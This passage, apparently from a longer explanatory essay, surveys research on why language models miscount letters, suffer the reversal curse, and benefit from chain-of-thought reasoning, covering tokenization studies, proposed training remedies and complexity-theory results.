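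For GPT-5 Chat, this is about as clear a sign as one could get from outside that a model can give the famous answer without being able to count letters. Three is also the right answer to the "strawberry" question, which may not be a coincidence. The other models' results suggest that they can count letters. Far fewer people had written about the b's in "blueberry" before that week than about the r's in "strawberry", yet most of the models counted them correctly every time, some of them without a separate chain of thought. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, spelled the word in its reply and checked each letter.

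A chain of thought didn't guarantee a correct answer either. In one of its failures, gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, guessed in its chain of thought that the answer was probably one, though it could have spelled out the word and counted. This is a different error from spelling a word and miscounting the letters.

Rabe and colleagues tried similar questions on chat products on 16 November 2025. The most advanced models now answered the original question correctly, but ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 still made errors when it was changed slightly. Gemini failed when they misspelled "strawberry" with an extra r and added a bracket. The misspelling is a good test because it makes the well-known answer wrong. They picked their examples from a few attempts to make the models fail, so the examples show that failures were easy to find, but not how common they were.

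Rabe and colleagues also believe that developers trained recent models on the "strawberry" question itself, and offer screenshots from January 2026 as evidence. Outsiders would find this hard to establish from a model's replies, because news stories and forum posts have repeated the question and its answer since 2024. A model could learn both from ordinary web text without anyone at the company deciding to teach it. Users who ask about other words are no better off in either case, but the distinction matters for the neglect view, which depends on evidence of what developers chose to work on.

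### What goes wrong inside the model

Models may struggle to count letters because tokens make letters hard to learn. Ordinary text rarely spells words out, and a model needs the spelling of tens of thousands of tokens. This is more defensible than the usual explanation, that a model cannot count letters because it never sees them, which can't be literally right. A model that spells words correctly must have learned the letters from somewhere, and McCoy and colleagues found that the models they tested could spell.

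Cosma, Ruseti and colleagues (2025) support this version in *The Strawberry Problem*. They used 19 artificial tasks to track when a model acquires such abilities during training, and found that the abilities appear suddenly and only late. They explain the pattern with percolation, a theory of how connections spread through a network. If you add links between points at random, the points form small separate clusters until the number of links passes a threshold, after which most of them quickly join into one large cluster. Cosma and colleagues suggest that learning which letters make up a token is not fundamentally different from learning commonsense facts.

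If they are right, a failure that looks permanent when a researcher tests a model before the jump might disappear with more training, even if nobody tried to fix it. That would count against the neglect view. But the tasks were artificial, so they don't show how much ordinary training a commercial model would need.

Two larger tests seem to disagree about how tokens cause errors. Uzan and Pinter measured the correlation between each property of a word and whether the model answered correctly, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. For counting a given letter, the average correlation was only −0.05 for the number of tokens in the word, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the number of times the letter appears.

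In *SyntaxBench* (October 2026), Larni, Nahed and colleagues reported a much stronger effect on a different task, counting all the characters in a string rather than the occurrences of one letter. With reasoning switched off, the models counted correctly for 97.7 percent of single-token English words, but only 46.2 percent of those with six or more tokens. Larni and colleagues conclude that tokenization affects accuracy.

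A word of six tokens is usually long, though, and long words are harder anyway. Larni and colleagues also ran a better test, using random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Random strings average about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English, so they take up more tokens. If the number of tokens caused the errors, the random strings should have been harder. Most comparisons showed no reliable difference, and in 23 of the 25 that did, the random strings were easier.

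The two sets of results are consistent if the size of the tokens matters more than their number. When a token is one or two letters long, the model has little to recall about its spelling. Uzan and Pinter found direct evidence of this in the questions about position. Models were less accurate when the letter they had to find was in a longer token, and for GPT-4o no other property they measured was more closely related to errors. In a typical mistake from Larni and colleagues' test, Gemma4-31B counted eleven letters in "undeclared" instead of ten. It had received the word as the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared".

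Datta and colleagues looked inside smaller models to find where the count goes wrong. For each layer, they trained a probe to read from the network's internal values how many times a letter occurs in a word, then tested it on words it had not seen in training. At the last token of a word, the probe was right more than 80 percent of the time in most layers, even when the model itself went on to give the wrong answer.

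Datta and colleagues then read from each layer which answer the model would have given if it had stopped there. When the models answered incorrectly, the last layers had moved probability away from the correct count and toward the model's habitual answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer raised the probability of "1" by about 30 percent on average. In Llama-3.2-3B, which spread its answers almost evenly over one, two and three, the effect was about 7 percent. Datta and colleagues call this suppression, and say that models often compute the right answer internally but don't output it.

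The evidence for that last claim is weaker than the evidence that the model contains the letter information. A probe learns from thousands of labeled examples how to turn internal values into a count, so it may do some of the counting itself. Its accuracy also fell below 80 percent at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so some of the information had been lost by then. Datta and colleagues found no component that specialized in carrying letter information to that point.

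Still, their results rule out the simple explanation that the model has no information to work from. They fit the computation view quite well, since a common answer overrides a correct one. They also fit the detour view, on which the model has the information it needs but fails to combine it in time. They can't show whether the same thing happens in the large models of 2026, because the study examined the internals of small models from 2024. It also tested no remedy.

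### Which remedies carry over to new words

If the difficulty lies in the tokens, one remedy is to give the model the letters as well. Rabe and colleagues did this by changing each token's embedding, its list of numbers inside the network. They gave each of the 256 possible bytes its own list of numbers (an English letter takes up one byte), and combined the lists for a token's first 16 bytes with a marker of each byte's position. The new embedding is the average of this spelling part and the usual one:

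e(token) = ½ [e_usual(token) + e_spelling(token)].

Two versions of a model with roughly 800 million parameters trained on the same text in the same order, one with the new embeddings and one without. The ordinary version completed a sentence about the r's in "strawberry" with "2", and the altered version with "3". On 2,450 other counting questions, accuracy was 12.6 percent for the ordinary version and 27.4 percent for the altered one. On questions about which letter is in a given position, it was 10.3 and 16.2 percent. Neither version could write any word backwards.

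The gain carried over to new words, since the researchers hadn't trained either model on counting questions. But it is rather small. The model now receives the spelling of every token and still gets nearly three-quarters of the counts wrong, so tokenization can't be the whole explanation. A model this size is poor at almost everything, though, and a larger one might make better use of the letters. Other researchers have built a model that works on bytes instead of ordinary tokens. According to *Toward LLMs That Understand Misspellings*, it beat Llama 3 on spelling.

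Training an existing model further takes fewer resources than designing a new one, and how much it helps with new questions depends on how similar they are to the practised ones. Xu and Ma used 500 words and four kinds of question: how often a letter occurs, whether a word contains a given string, how long the word is, and how many different letters it has. Training on one kind hardly helped with the others. Models that developers had specialized in mathematics or programming also miscounted letters, so skill at harder tasks doesn't seem to make a model good at counting letters.

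*StringLLM* (2024) reports much larger gains from extra training, but it trained models to answer by writing programs, and the code did the counting. Average scores on string-processing tasks rose by 39 points for Gemma-2-9b, 43 for Llama-3.1-8B and 57 for Mistral-7B, while scores on general tests changed by less than 1.5 points. Mistral-7B went from 14 to 74 percent on random strings, which are very unlikely to have appeared in its training data. Writing code may be all a user needs, provided that the product lets the model run code and the model does so.

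Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TASE*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-14B on automatically generated examples of ten tasks, including counting the parts of words, rearranging words and solving riddles about spelling. Most claims about reasoning training lack a before-and-after comparison of one base model, which this study comes close to providing. The average score rose from 11.7 to 16.1 percent when they rewarded only correct answers, and to 20.4 percent when they also gave credit for nearly correct ones.

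The gains were uneven. Scores rose from 20.6 to 32.3 percent on counting the parts of words, and from 23.9 to 49.9 percent on counting how often an item occurs in a text. Scores on riddles rose by less than a percentage point, and one list-reordering task stayed at 0.2 percent. The training examples came from the same software that had produced most of the test, so even the better results show only that the model could handle new questions of a kind it had practised.

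Letting the model reason before it answers generalizes best. Xu and Ma compared it with extra training and worked examples in the prompt, and found it the most robust and efficient of the three. One would expect this from the "strawberry" example, since spelling a word out works for any word the model can spell, not just one whose letter count it has memorized.

### From models to reasoning models

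Zhao and colleagues also gave their ten tasks to more than 30 existing models in English, Chinese and Korean, and to three native speakers of each language. One task was to count the parts of a word or character: letters in English, radicals (the recurring elements of Chinese characters) in Chinese, and jamo (the letters inside a syllable block) in Korean. The native speakers scored 98.2 percent on this task. The three best models, all reasoning models, were Gemini 2.5 Pro with 77.7 percent, OpenAI's o3 with 75.5 and DeepSeek-R1 with 75.0. GPT-4.1 scored 49.3 and GPT-4o scored 40.5.

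These figures are not scores for counting letters, because the task pools three writing systems. Scores by language across all ten tasks suggest that much of the gap between o3 and people lies outside English. o3 scored 86.7 percent in English, compared with 91.5 for people, and 67.8 percent in Korean, compared with 91.7 for people. English speakers who conclude from their own tests that the failure is gone may be testing in the language where it has faded most.

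Newer training improved scores more than greater size did. Qwen3-4B scored 46.1 percent at counting parts, compared with 26.3 percent for Qwen2.5-72B, an older model with eighteen times as many parameters. Within the Qwen3 family, increasing the parameters from 4 to 32 billion added about eleven points. Qwen3 models can write a chain of thought before answering, which may explain part of the improvement between generations.

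DeepSeek built DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on the same base model, so comparing them gives a closer look at the effect of reasoning training. R1 was less than four points ahead of V3 at counting the parts of words, but 31 points ahead at counting how often an item occurs in a text. Reasoning training seems to have helped more with keeping count than with knowing what a written character is made of. This is plausible because a model can keep a tally in its chain of thought, but writing more doesn't supply a spelling it never learned.

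Zhao and colleagues also compared prompts with and without an instruction to reason step by step. The average over all tasks rose from 24.6 to 37.3 percent for o1-mini and from 12.8 to 18.5 percent for GPT-3.5-turbo. For Doubao-lite, a small model from ByteDance, it barely changed. (OpenAI's o1-mini reasons before it answers in any case, so here the instruction can only have changed how it did so.)

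### The models of 2026

Chat products in 2026 still miscount letters in public, including the p's in "Google" and the e's in "seventeen". Neither incident tested the strongest model with its reasoning switched on.

Larni and colleagues tested newer models under more controlled conditions, but only open models with up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model up to four worked examples and allowed only a short answer in a fixed format. With four examples and reasoning off, accuracy at giving the length of a string rose with size in the Qwen3.5 family, from 69.8 percent at 2 billion parameters to 88.0 percent at 9 billion and 95.8 percent at 27 billion. This is a fair test of size, and the results are much more orderly than those of the 2024 models.

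Gemma4-31B scored about equally well, and near the ceiling, with reasoning on and off at four tasks: giving a string's length, finding whether it contains a letter, recognizing a palindrome, and picking the longest of several strings. This counts against a strict form of the detour view, under which the weakness should return as soon as the chain of thought is removed. The newer models seem to have acquired much of the ability to answer these short questions in a single pass. The improvement may not extend to counting a chosen letter, however, which is harder than any of the four tasks that involve a single word because the model has to find every occurrence and add them up.

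Reasoning sometimes lowered accuracy. With four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B scored 95.2 percent at recognizing palindromes with reasoning off and 88.6 percent with it on. Nearly all of the drop came from rejecting real palindromes. With no examples, reasoning raised the score from 91.9 to 95.5 percent. Larni and colleagues suggest that the chain of thought interfered with a task the model could already do. Since the effect depends on the examples in the prompt, it looks more like a quirk of one model's training than a general drawback of reasoning.

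The hardest of their tasks was to copy out the text between two given character positions, such as the 812th and the 830th, in a document of 200 to 500 words. The best model, GPT-OSS-20B, succeeded 6.75 percent of the time, and most of the others almost never did. People would also find this tedious, and many would lose count. The weakness matters in a system that edits documents or code, but a few lines of ordinary software can do the task perfectly, and Larni and colleagues recommend using software for it.

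## The reversal curse, in which facts learned in one order fail in the other

Newer models count letters better than older ones, even when they have to answer immediately, but the reversal curse has changed far less in controlled tests. A model trained on a sentence saying that Ilse Brandt is the keeper of the Skarholm lighthouse can usually say what she does, but it may be no better at naming the lighthouse's keeper than if it had never read the sentence.

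### Invented people and celebrities' parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the failure in *The Reversal Curse*. In their first experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on short sentences about fictional people. GPT-4 generated the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* that random pairing keeps the invented facts from conflicting with the model's original training text.

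Thirty of the facts put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and another thirty put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Berglund and colleagues trained GPT-3 on thirty wordings of each of these sixty facts, always in the same order. They also included thirty other facts in both orders, so that it could learn that such sentences can be reversed. They then asked about the first sixty facts in new wordings.

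| Order in training | Question in the same order (% correct) | Question in the reverse order (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

The 50.0 is low partly because a model is less likely to match a long description word for word than a name.

A model could score zero and still have learned something, if the right name had become more probable without becoming the most probable. Berglund and colleagues checked for this by comparing the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same set. They found no significant difference in any of twelve runs, three for each of four sizes of GPT-3. In eleven of the runs, the correct name was slightly less probable than the random one. Raising the number of training sentences to 40,000 didn't help the smallest model, and Llama-7B failed in the same way.

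The second experiment used real people and no extra training. Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities, and it named a parent 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it the parent in each pair and asked for the child. GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but it couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. It named the child in 33 percent of the pairs, even though it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer.

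This experiment is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. Outsiders don't know what GPT-4 was trained on, and its training data may have included some of these facts in both orders. OpenAI may also have trained it to avoid naming private individuals' relatives, though the Llama-1 models, which had no such training, showed the same gap. The two questions also differ in more than order, since a celebrity's name appears in a great deal of text and the mother's may appear in only a handful of articles. The experiment with invented people is better evidence because the researchers controlled all the training text about them.

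Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, however, not in fine-tuning. Berglund and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Grosse and others that estimated how much individual pretraining texts influence an answer in models of up to 52 billion parameters. Texts that gave the fact in the same order as the question had far more influence than texts that gave it in reverse.

### A fact in the weights and a fact in the prompt

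GPT-3 can reverse a fact if the fact is in its prompt. Berglund and colleagues put the same invented sentences into the prompt, after three worked examples, and asked for the other direction. All four model sizes scored 100 percent on both tasks, except the smallest, which scored 96.7 percent on one. So the models have the necessary logic. When the sentence is in the prompt, the network has access to both halves of it while answering. After training, it has only the changes the sentence made to its weights.

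The reversal curse is odd even for a system that learns only to predict text and has no reason to respect logic. Writers often vary the order in which they state a fact, sometimes within one paragraph, so learning from "A is B" should make a good predictor give "B is A" a higher probability, as Berglund and colleagues point out. Since the reversed sentence is probable text, the computation view can't explain the curse just by the fact that models are trained to produce probable text. The explanation has to come from how training changes the weights.

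### Why one column changes and the other does not

Imagine a model whose only weights are a table of scores. Each column belongs to an input token and each row to a possible next token, so the cell Y(B, A) holds the score for B coming after A. To predict what follows A, the model reads down column A and turns the scores into probabilities:

P(B | A) = exp Y(B, A) / Σ exp Y(C, A),

where the sum runs over every token C in the vocabulary.

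Training on the sequence "A B" lowers the loss −log P(B | A), which depends only on the scores in column A. The slope of the loss is P(B | A) − 1 for the cell Y(B, A) and P(C | A) for every other cell Y(C, A). A training step therefore raises Y(B, A) and lowers the other scores in the column. The slope is zero for every cell in column B, so the step leaves those scores unchanged.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "Brandt", "Moen", "keeper" and "mayor", and all the scores start at 0, so that every token has a probability of 0.25 after any other. One training step of size 1 on the sequence "Brandt keeper" raises the score of "keeper" in the "Brandt" column to 0.75 and lowers the other three to −0.25. The probability of "keeper" after "Brandt" rises to 0.48, and with more steps it approaches 1. The reverse question uses the "keeper" column, where all four scores are still 0, so the probability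 of "Brandt" after "keeper" stays at 0.25 however long the training lasts. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (Jeon, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, the forward probability goes to 1 while the reverse probability stays at exactly one divided by the size of the vocabulary.

This derivation may not seem to apply to real networks, because a table can't generalize, whereas tokens in a real network share weights, so training on one could affect another. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, tested whether shared weights are enough to prevent the reversal curse. They represented each token by a random list of d numbers and computed the score of y after x as xᵀΘy, where Θ is a single matrix of weights that all tokens use. To help the model generalize,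 they trained it on every pair but one in both orders, and on the last pair in only one.

Even so, they proved that if d is large enough, then with high probability

L_rev(t) / L_rev(0) ≥ (L(t) / L(0))^ε

at every time t during training. L is the loss on the training examples, L_rev is the loss on the one missing reversal, and ε is a number that can be as close to zero as you like, provided that d is large. Take ε = 0.01, and suppose training has cut L to a thousandth of its starting value. The right-hand side is then 0.93, so the reverse loss has fallen by at most 7 percent while the model was learning everything else almost perfectly.

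They extended the result to one-layer transformers, under further assumptions, and saw the same asymmetry in experiments with multi-layer transformers. Their method also predicts that a model trained separately on "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" will struggle with latent composition, which here means going from A to C without a chain of thought.

A developer could in principle use a training loss that treats both directions alike, but Zhu, Huang and colleagues explain that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn to write "tall is John". Ordinary training preserves word order, and the reversal curse seems to be partly a side effect of that.

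### Word order or the meaning of "father"

A model might also fail to reverse a fact because it doesn't know that "son" is the inverse of "father". Most tests don't distinguish this cause from word order. In January 2026, Zhu, Liu and colleagues separated the two in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* by training small models from scratch on invented families.

Suppose the only training text about a pair of people is "A is the father of B". To answer "Who is the son of A?", the model has to invert the relation, but it still goes from A to B, as in training. "Who is the father of B?" keeps the relation as it was in training but requires the model to go from B to A. If the failure came from the meaning of the relation, the first question should be harder than the second.

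With suitable amounts of training, the models answered more than 95 percent of questions of the first kind correctly, but their accuracy on questions in the reversed order was far lower. The same gap appeared for symmetric relations such as "friend", where there is no inverse word to learn. For facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders, accuracy was almost identical in the two directions.

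These were GPT-2-style models trained on sentences from a few templates. Zhu, Liu and colleagues also continued the training of an existing GPT-2 model but didn't test it for reversal, so their results don't show whether the finding holds for models that learned from ordinary text. Within their setting the finding is hard to dispute, because the models had learned what "father" and "son" meant and still couldn't state the facts in reverse order.

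### One concept, stored in two places

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, a paper for ICLR 2026, found a setting in which ordinary transformers learn reversal, so left-to-right training does not make it impossible.

The experiment used six invented pairs of inverse relations, such as "husband of" and "wife of", and two separate groups of invented entities. The model saw all the facts about the first group in both directions, and each fact about the second group in only one. It then had to supply the missing directions. In the first version, each entity was a single nameless unit with its own list of numbers inside the network, as though the model could read concepts directly.

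Under these conditions, standard transformers learned to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. Wang and Sun scored them by mean reciprocal rank, which averages a score of 1 for each correct answer the model ranks first, ½ for each it ranks second, and so on. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.98, and even one-layer models did well. The proofs by Zhu, Huang and colleagues depend on special assumptions that these models evidently don't meet.

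Wang and Sun then gave every entity a name made of two tokens, like a first name and a surname, with ten entities sharing each token. Accuracy on reversed facts fell to 0.0 percent, regardless of the network's depth.

They think names cause two problems, the first of which is inconsistency. When a model reads "Mary Stone", it combines the parts of the name into a concept in its lower layers. When it is about to write "Mary Stone", it forms a representation of her in its upper layers. Training doesn't force these two representations to match, so what the model learns about her as an answer doesn't carry over when she is the subject of a question.

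The second is entanglement, or interference between concepts during learning. Let a and b be the representations of two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names set off one step earlier in the network. Wang and Sun show that a training step of size η changes a by

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(α·β) ∂L/∂b.

The first term moves a in the direction that reduces the model's errors about that person. The second term moves it in a direction meant for someone else, by an amount that depends on how much the two people's patterns overlap. The patterns for two people called Anna overlap more than those for an Anna and a Tomasz, so training on a fact about one Anna disturbs what the model has stored about the other.

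To test the first idea, they built a version of the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which Yann LeCun proposed in 2022. It predicts the next concept's internal representation instead of its name. During training, the model had to pick the right representation out of all those in the same batch, which pushed it to use one representation for an entity in both roles. The model learned reversal to a considerable degree. Deeper versions did worse, and their performance dropped to nearly zero when twenty entities shared each part of a name. One would expect both results from entanglement.

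Making the network wider improved results slightly. Replacing part of it with a memory layer, which gives each name something close to its own slot, improved them a great deal, even though the versions with and without the layer had almost the same number of parameters (61.4 million and 61.1 million). Adding a memory layer to an ordinary next-token model did not help, apparently because the inconsistency has to be removed first.

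Wang and Sun acknowledge that they built in a lot by hand. They told the model where in its input the concepts were, and the memory layer relies on a one-to-one match between names and entities, which rules out most real text. Their experiments make a good case that reversal breaks down at names in these small models, but they don't yet show that inconsistency and entanglement stopped GPT-4 from identifying Tom Cruise when given his mother's name.

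They also looked at uses for reversal beyond answering trivia questions. A model that has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" has to reverse the last fact before it can store that Z equals 8. On large puzzles like this, with up to about 6,500 facts each, their model outperformed o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had all the facts in the prompt. They had designed their model for this task, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach would do better on other tasks.

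### What each remedy changes

The remedies can be compared by how they change the table of scores. To answer the reverse question, the model needs something in column B that points to A, and each remedy is a way of putting it there.

The most direct remedy is to change the training text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every passage twice, once as written and once with the words in reverse, keeping names intact. The lighthouse sentence becomes "lighthouse Skarholm the of keeper the is Ilse Brandt", so the model sees the description before the name. They report much better results on reversal tasks than ordinary training gives with the same amount of computation. Other researchers reorder the segments of a sentence instead.

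Golovneva and colleagues argue that training on more ordinary text wouldn't fix the reversal curse. A few facts appear online constantly and most appear rarely, so even a model trained on the whole internet would see many facts in only one order.

Masked training keeps the text in its original order but hides some of the words, and the model fills them in using the text on both sides. Given "[blank] is the keeper", it has to predict "Ilse Brandt", which trains it to go from the role to the name. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal task where Llama scored 0. They also raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points with their own bidirectional fine-tuning method.

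Masked diffusion models write whole texts by filling in blanks, in any order. Jeon and colleagues point out that masking alone doesn't fully explain their success on reversed questions, because the model was trained with the blank before "keeper" and the reverse question puts it after. They show that in a one-layer model the stored link from "keeper" to "Brandt" doesn't depend on position. Position affects only how strongly the blank attends to "keeper", and the attention strengths for the two orders tend to rise and fall together.

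In a test on short sequences, reverse accuracy depended on how the model encoded position. It was 11.5 percent with an encoding that mixes position into the stored content, 43.1 percent with the kind most current models use, and 99.8 percent with one that adds only a fixed bias for distance. An ordinary one-layer model scored zero in the same test.

The Identity Bridge is a strange remedy because the sentences it adds contain no new information. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on facts such as "the name of Alice's husband is Bob" and added statements such as "the wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and "the name of Bob is Bob". None of the training sentences stated the fact in reverse, from Bob to Alice.

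A simplified version of their proof shows why this can help. Take a table for two people and leave the relations out:

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The 1 at the bottom left is the fact the model learned, the other two 1s are the identity statements, and x is the reversal, which the model was not taught. Ma and colleagues show that, in a one-layer transformer of a certain form, training tends toward the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that stays low when the columns are similar. For a table of this size, the square of the norm is the sum of the squared cells plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here that is 3 + x² + 2|1 − x|, which is smallest when x = 1, so the model fills in the reversal because this makes the table simpler. Without the identity statements, the expression is 1 + x² + 2|x|, which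 is smallest when x = 0, so the model does not learn the reversal.

Results in real models are less consistent. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on 100 couples in this way, answered about half of the reverse questions, compared with none after training on the forward facts alone. Its accuracy was nearly 100 percent when the names were one-token numbers but 10 percent when they were three tokens long, which fits Wang and Sun's view that names are the obstacle. The wording also mattered. With the plainer sentence "the name of Alice is Alice", the model never learned to reverse the facts and tended instead to learn a shortcut, replying that the wife of Bob is Bob.

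| Remedy | What changes | Reversal accuracy with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill-in fine-tuning of Llama (Lv and colleagues) | Training task | About 70 points higher | 0% |
| Masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream (Jeon and colleagues) | Training task and direction of reading | 35 to 82% | 0 to 16% in three ordinary models |
| Identity Bridge, Llama-3.2-1B (Ma and colleagues) | Training text, with no reversed facts | About 50% | 0% |
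| Both orders in the text, small models (Zhu, Liu and colleagues) | Training text | Nearly equal to forward accuracy | Far below forward accuracy |

The percentages come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the remedies. But the table is evidence against the strongest form of the computation view, which holds that any model that predicts the next token must have this weakness. Ma and colleagues' remedy kept the architecture and the training task, and never showed the model a reversed fact.

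### Two entries for one fact

A model that answers in both directions may still not have learned that the two answers express the same fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, April 2026) compared BERT, which reads the text on both sides of a blank, with Gemma-3 4B, a left-to-right model trained for the study on passages that were each preceded by a masked copy of the same passage.

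Both methods worked to some extent. On Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, BERT reached 86.4 percent accuracy in the reverse direction and Gemma reached 45.0 percent. On nonsense words, they reached 60.2 and 16.7 percent. Coda-Forno and colleagues then repeated the training without ever masking the entity that answers the reverse question. Accuracy fell to 0 percent on every dataset they tried, so the models had learned the reverse direction only because masking had made them practise predicting that entity.

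They also compared the networks' internal states. The states for "A, therefore B" and "B, therefore A" were no closer to each other than to those for unrelated facts, although they should have been if the model stored each fact once and used it in both directions. Using a simple probe, they also found no consistent step that leads from a fact to its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model keeps two separate entries, although they acknowledge that this kind of probe could have missed a more complicated link.

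In terms of the table, their finding is consistent with that of Jeon and colleagues, who say that forward training strengthens a link the reverse question can reuse. The same masked sentence can train either the A-to-B cell or the B-to-A cell, depending on which word the software hides. The link that Jeon and colleagues describe is the B-to-A cell, used with the blank in two different positions, and it is still separate from the A-to-B cell.

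Two entries work as well as one for someone who only wants the lighthouse keeper's name, but they can cause errors when a fact changes. If Brandt retires and a developer corrects one entry, the other may still list her as the keeper. Wang and Sun object more generally that such remedies avoid the problem, because they supply the second direction without getting the model to infer it from the first. By that standard, the Identity Bridge comes closest to solving it, but Ma and colleagues didn't examine whether their model stores one entry or two.

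### Larger models and reasoning models

Size did nothing for the reversal curse in the original tests, although the largest GPT-3 had 500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

The best evidence on reasoning training comes from Jeon and colleagues, who fine-tuned three ordinary models on facts in one direction. They included one recent model, Qwen-3.5-4B, because of its reasoning training. It learned the forward facts best of the three, with 81 to 100 percent correct, but answered only 0 to 3 percent of the reversed questions correctly. Llama-3.1-8B, the oldest, did a little better in reverse, with 2 to 16 percent correct.

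But Jeon and colleagues limited each answer to 32 tokens, which leaves no room for a chain of thought. Their result is good evidence that a model with reasoning training still stores new facts in one direction, but it can't show how often such a model would reach the answer if it could write out its reasoning first.

Jeon, Ma and Coda-Forno and their colleagues also all used small models, with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the strongest model in any of the reversal tests above is the 2023 version of GPT-4. These tests don't show how the leading models of 2026 would do on invented facts.

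A correct answer from a current chatbot to the old celebrity questions would do little to show that the reversal curse is gone. As with "strawberry", a newer model has probably read the answer to the famous question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund and colleagues expected a similar effect on a larger scale, since a big enough collection of text gives many useful facts in both orders and so hides the curse. The curse should show most clearly for obscure facts, which few people have written down in both orders.

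A chain of thought can also lead a model to the right answer. Asked for the son of an obscure woman, a reasoning model can list men who might fit, recall each one's mother, and stop when the name matches. Each recall goes in the direction the model learned. Once it writes "his mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the fact is in its context, where even the smallest GPT-3 could reverse it. This is a nearly pure example of the detour view, and the method works only if the right man is on the list. A surname or a profession may narrow the search to a few people. A description like "the keeper of the Skarholm lighthouse" doesn't suggest any candidates, so the model would have to go through every person it has ever read about.

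Researchers could tell these routes apart by fine-tuning a reasoning model on facts about invented people, always stated in one order, and then testing it in the other order with no limit on its chain of thought. Because the facts are invented, the other order can't have appeared in its training data. They would also vary the number of people who fit the question. A model that has learned to reverse facts should need about as many tokens to find one composer among ten as among a thousand. If it is going through a list instead, its chain of thought should lengthen with the list, and its accuracy should fall once the list is too long to finish.

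## What a chain of thought can repair and where it stops helping

A model that can't name an obscure woman's son directly may still find him by writing out candidates and recalling each one's mother. Writing out steps helps with many other tasks, and theorists have partly explained why.

### Layers and written steps

A network has a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have computed. *The Specter Of Neuralese*, a commentator's essay on Astral Codex Ten, puts the number in leading models at around 100. A calculation that needs more sequential steps than the layers can perform won't fit into a single pass, but a chain of 500 tokens lets the model spread it over 500 passes.

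Parity is the question of whether a string has an odd number of 1s. A person can read along the string and remember one word, switching between "even" and "odd" at every 1. A model could write that word after each digit, which for 11000 gives "odd, even, even, even, even". Each word depends only on the previous word and the next digit, so each forward pass needs little computation, however long the string is.

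In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal studied how much a chain of thought adds to what a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, can compute. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can do in one reading of the input, including parity. If it grows polynomially, for example with the square or cube of the length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time (the class P), according to the summary of the result in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026).

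The proofs typically have the transformer imitate a simple computer. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), the written tokens record the computer's state and memory contents, and the model uses them to carry out the computation step by step.

Nearly all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without written steps inside a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, if its gates can check whether at least k of their inputs are on. Theorists believe that TC⁰ is much smaller than P, but nobody has proved it.

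Parity looks like a task that needs serial steps, but it belongs to TC⁰. Let T₁ be 1 if the string contains at least one 1, T₂ be 1 if it contains at least two, and so on, with each T being 0 otherwise. Then

T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

is 1 if the number of 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. For 11000, T₁ and T₂ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the result is 0. A circuit can compute all the T's side by side and combine them in the next layers, without going through the string in order. A better example of a serial task is following a ball under five cups while somebody swaps the cups many times. Nobody knows a way to do that in a fixed number of layers, and most theorists think there isn't one.

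So the theorem gives no reason for a single pass to fail at parity, especially on a short string. GPT-5.2 said that 11000 has an odd number of 1s, even though it had far more layers than five digits require. It lacked a learned procedure, and these proofs don't deal with learning. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines the class CoT(r(n)) as the problems that some transformer can decide in a number of written steps proportional to r(n), where n is the length of the input. This definition requires only that suitable weights exist, and training may never find them. Merrill and Sabharwal note that they studied what transformers can express, not what they can learn.

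### Combining two facts without writing

Latent composition is a good test of what a model can do without written steps because it needs only two lookups. But the test is unreliable with real facts. If the title *Frankenstein* and the year 1797 appeared in the same training article, a model may be able to give the birth year of the novel's author without first retrieving the name Mary Shelley.

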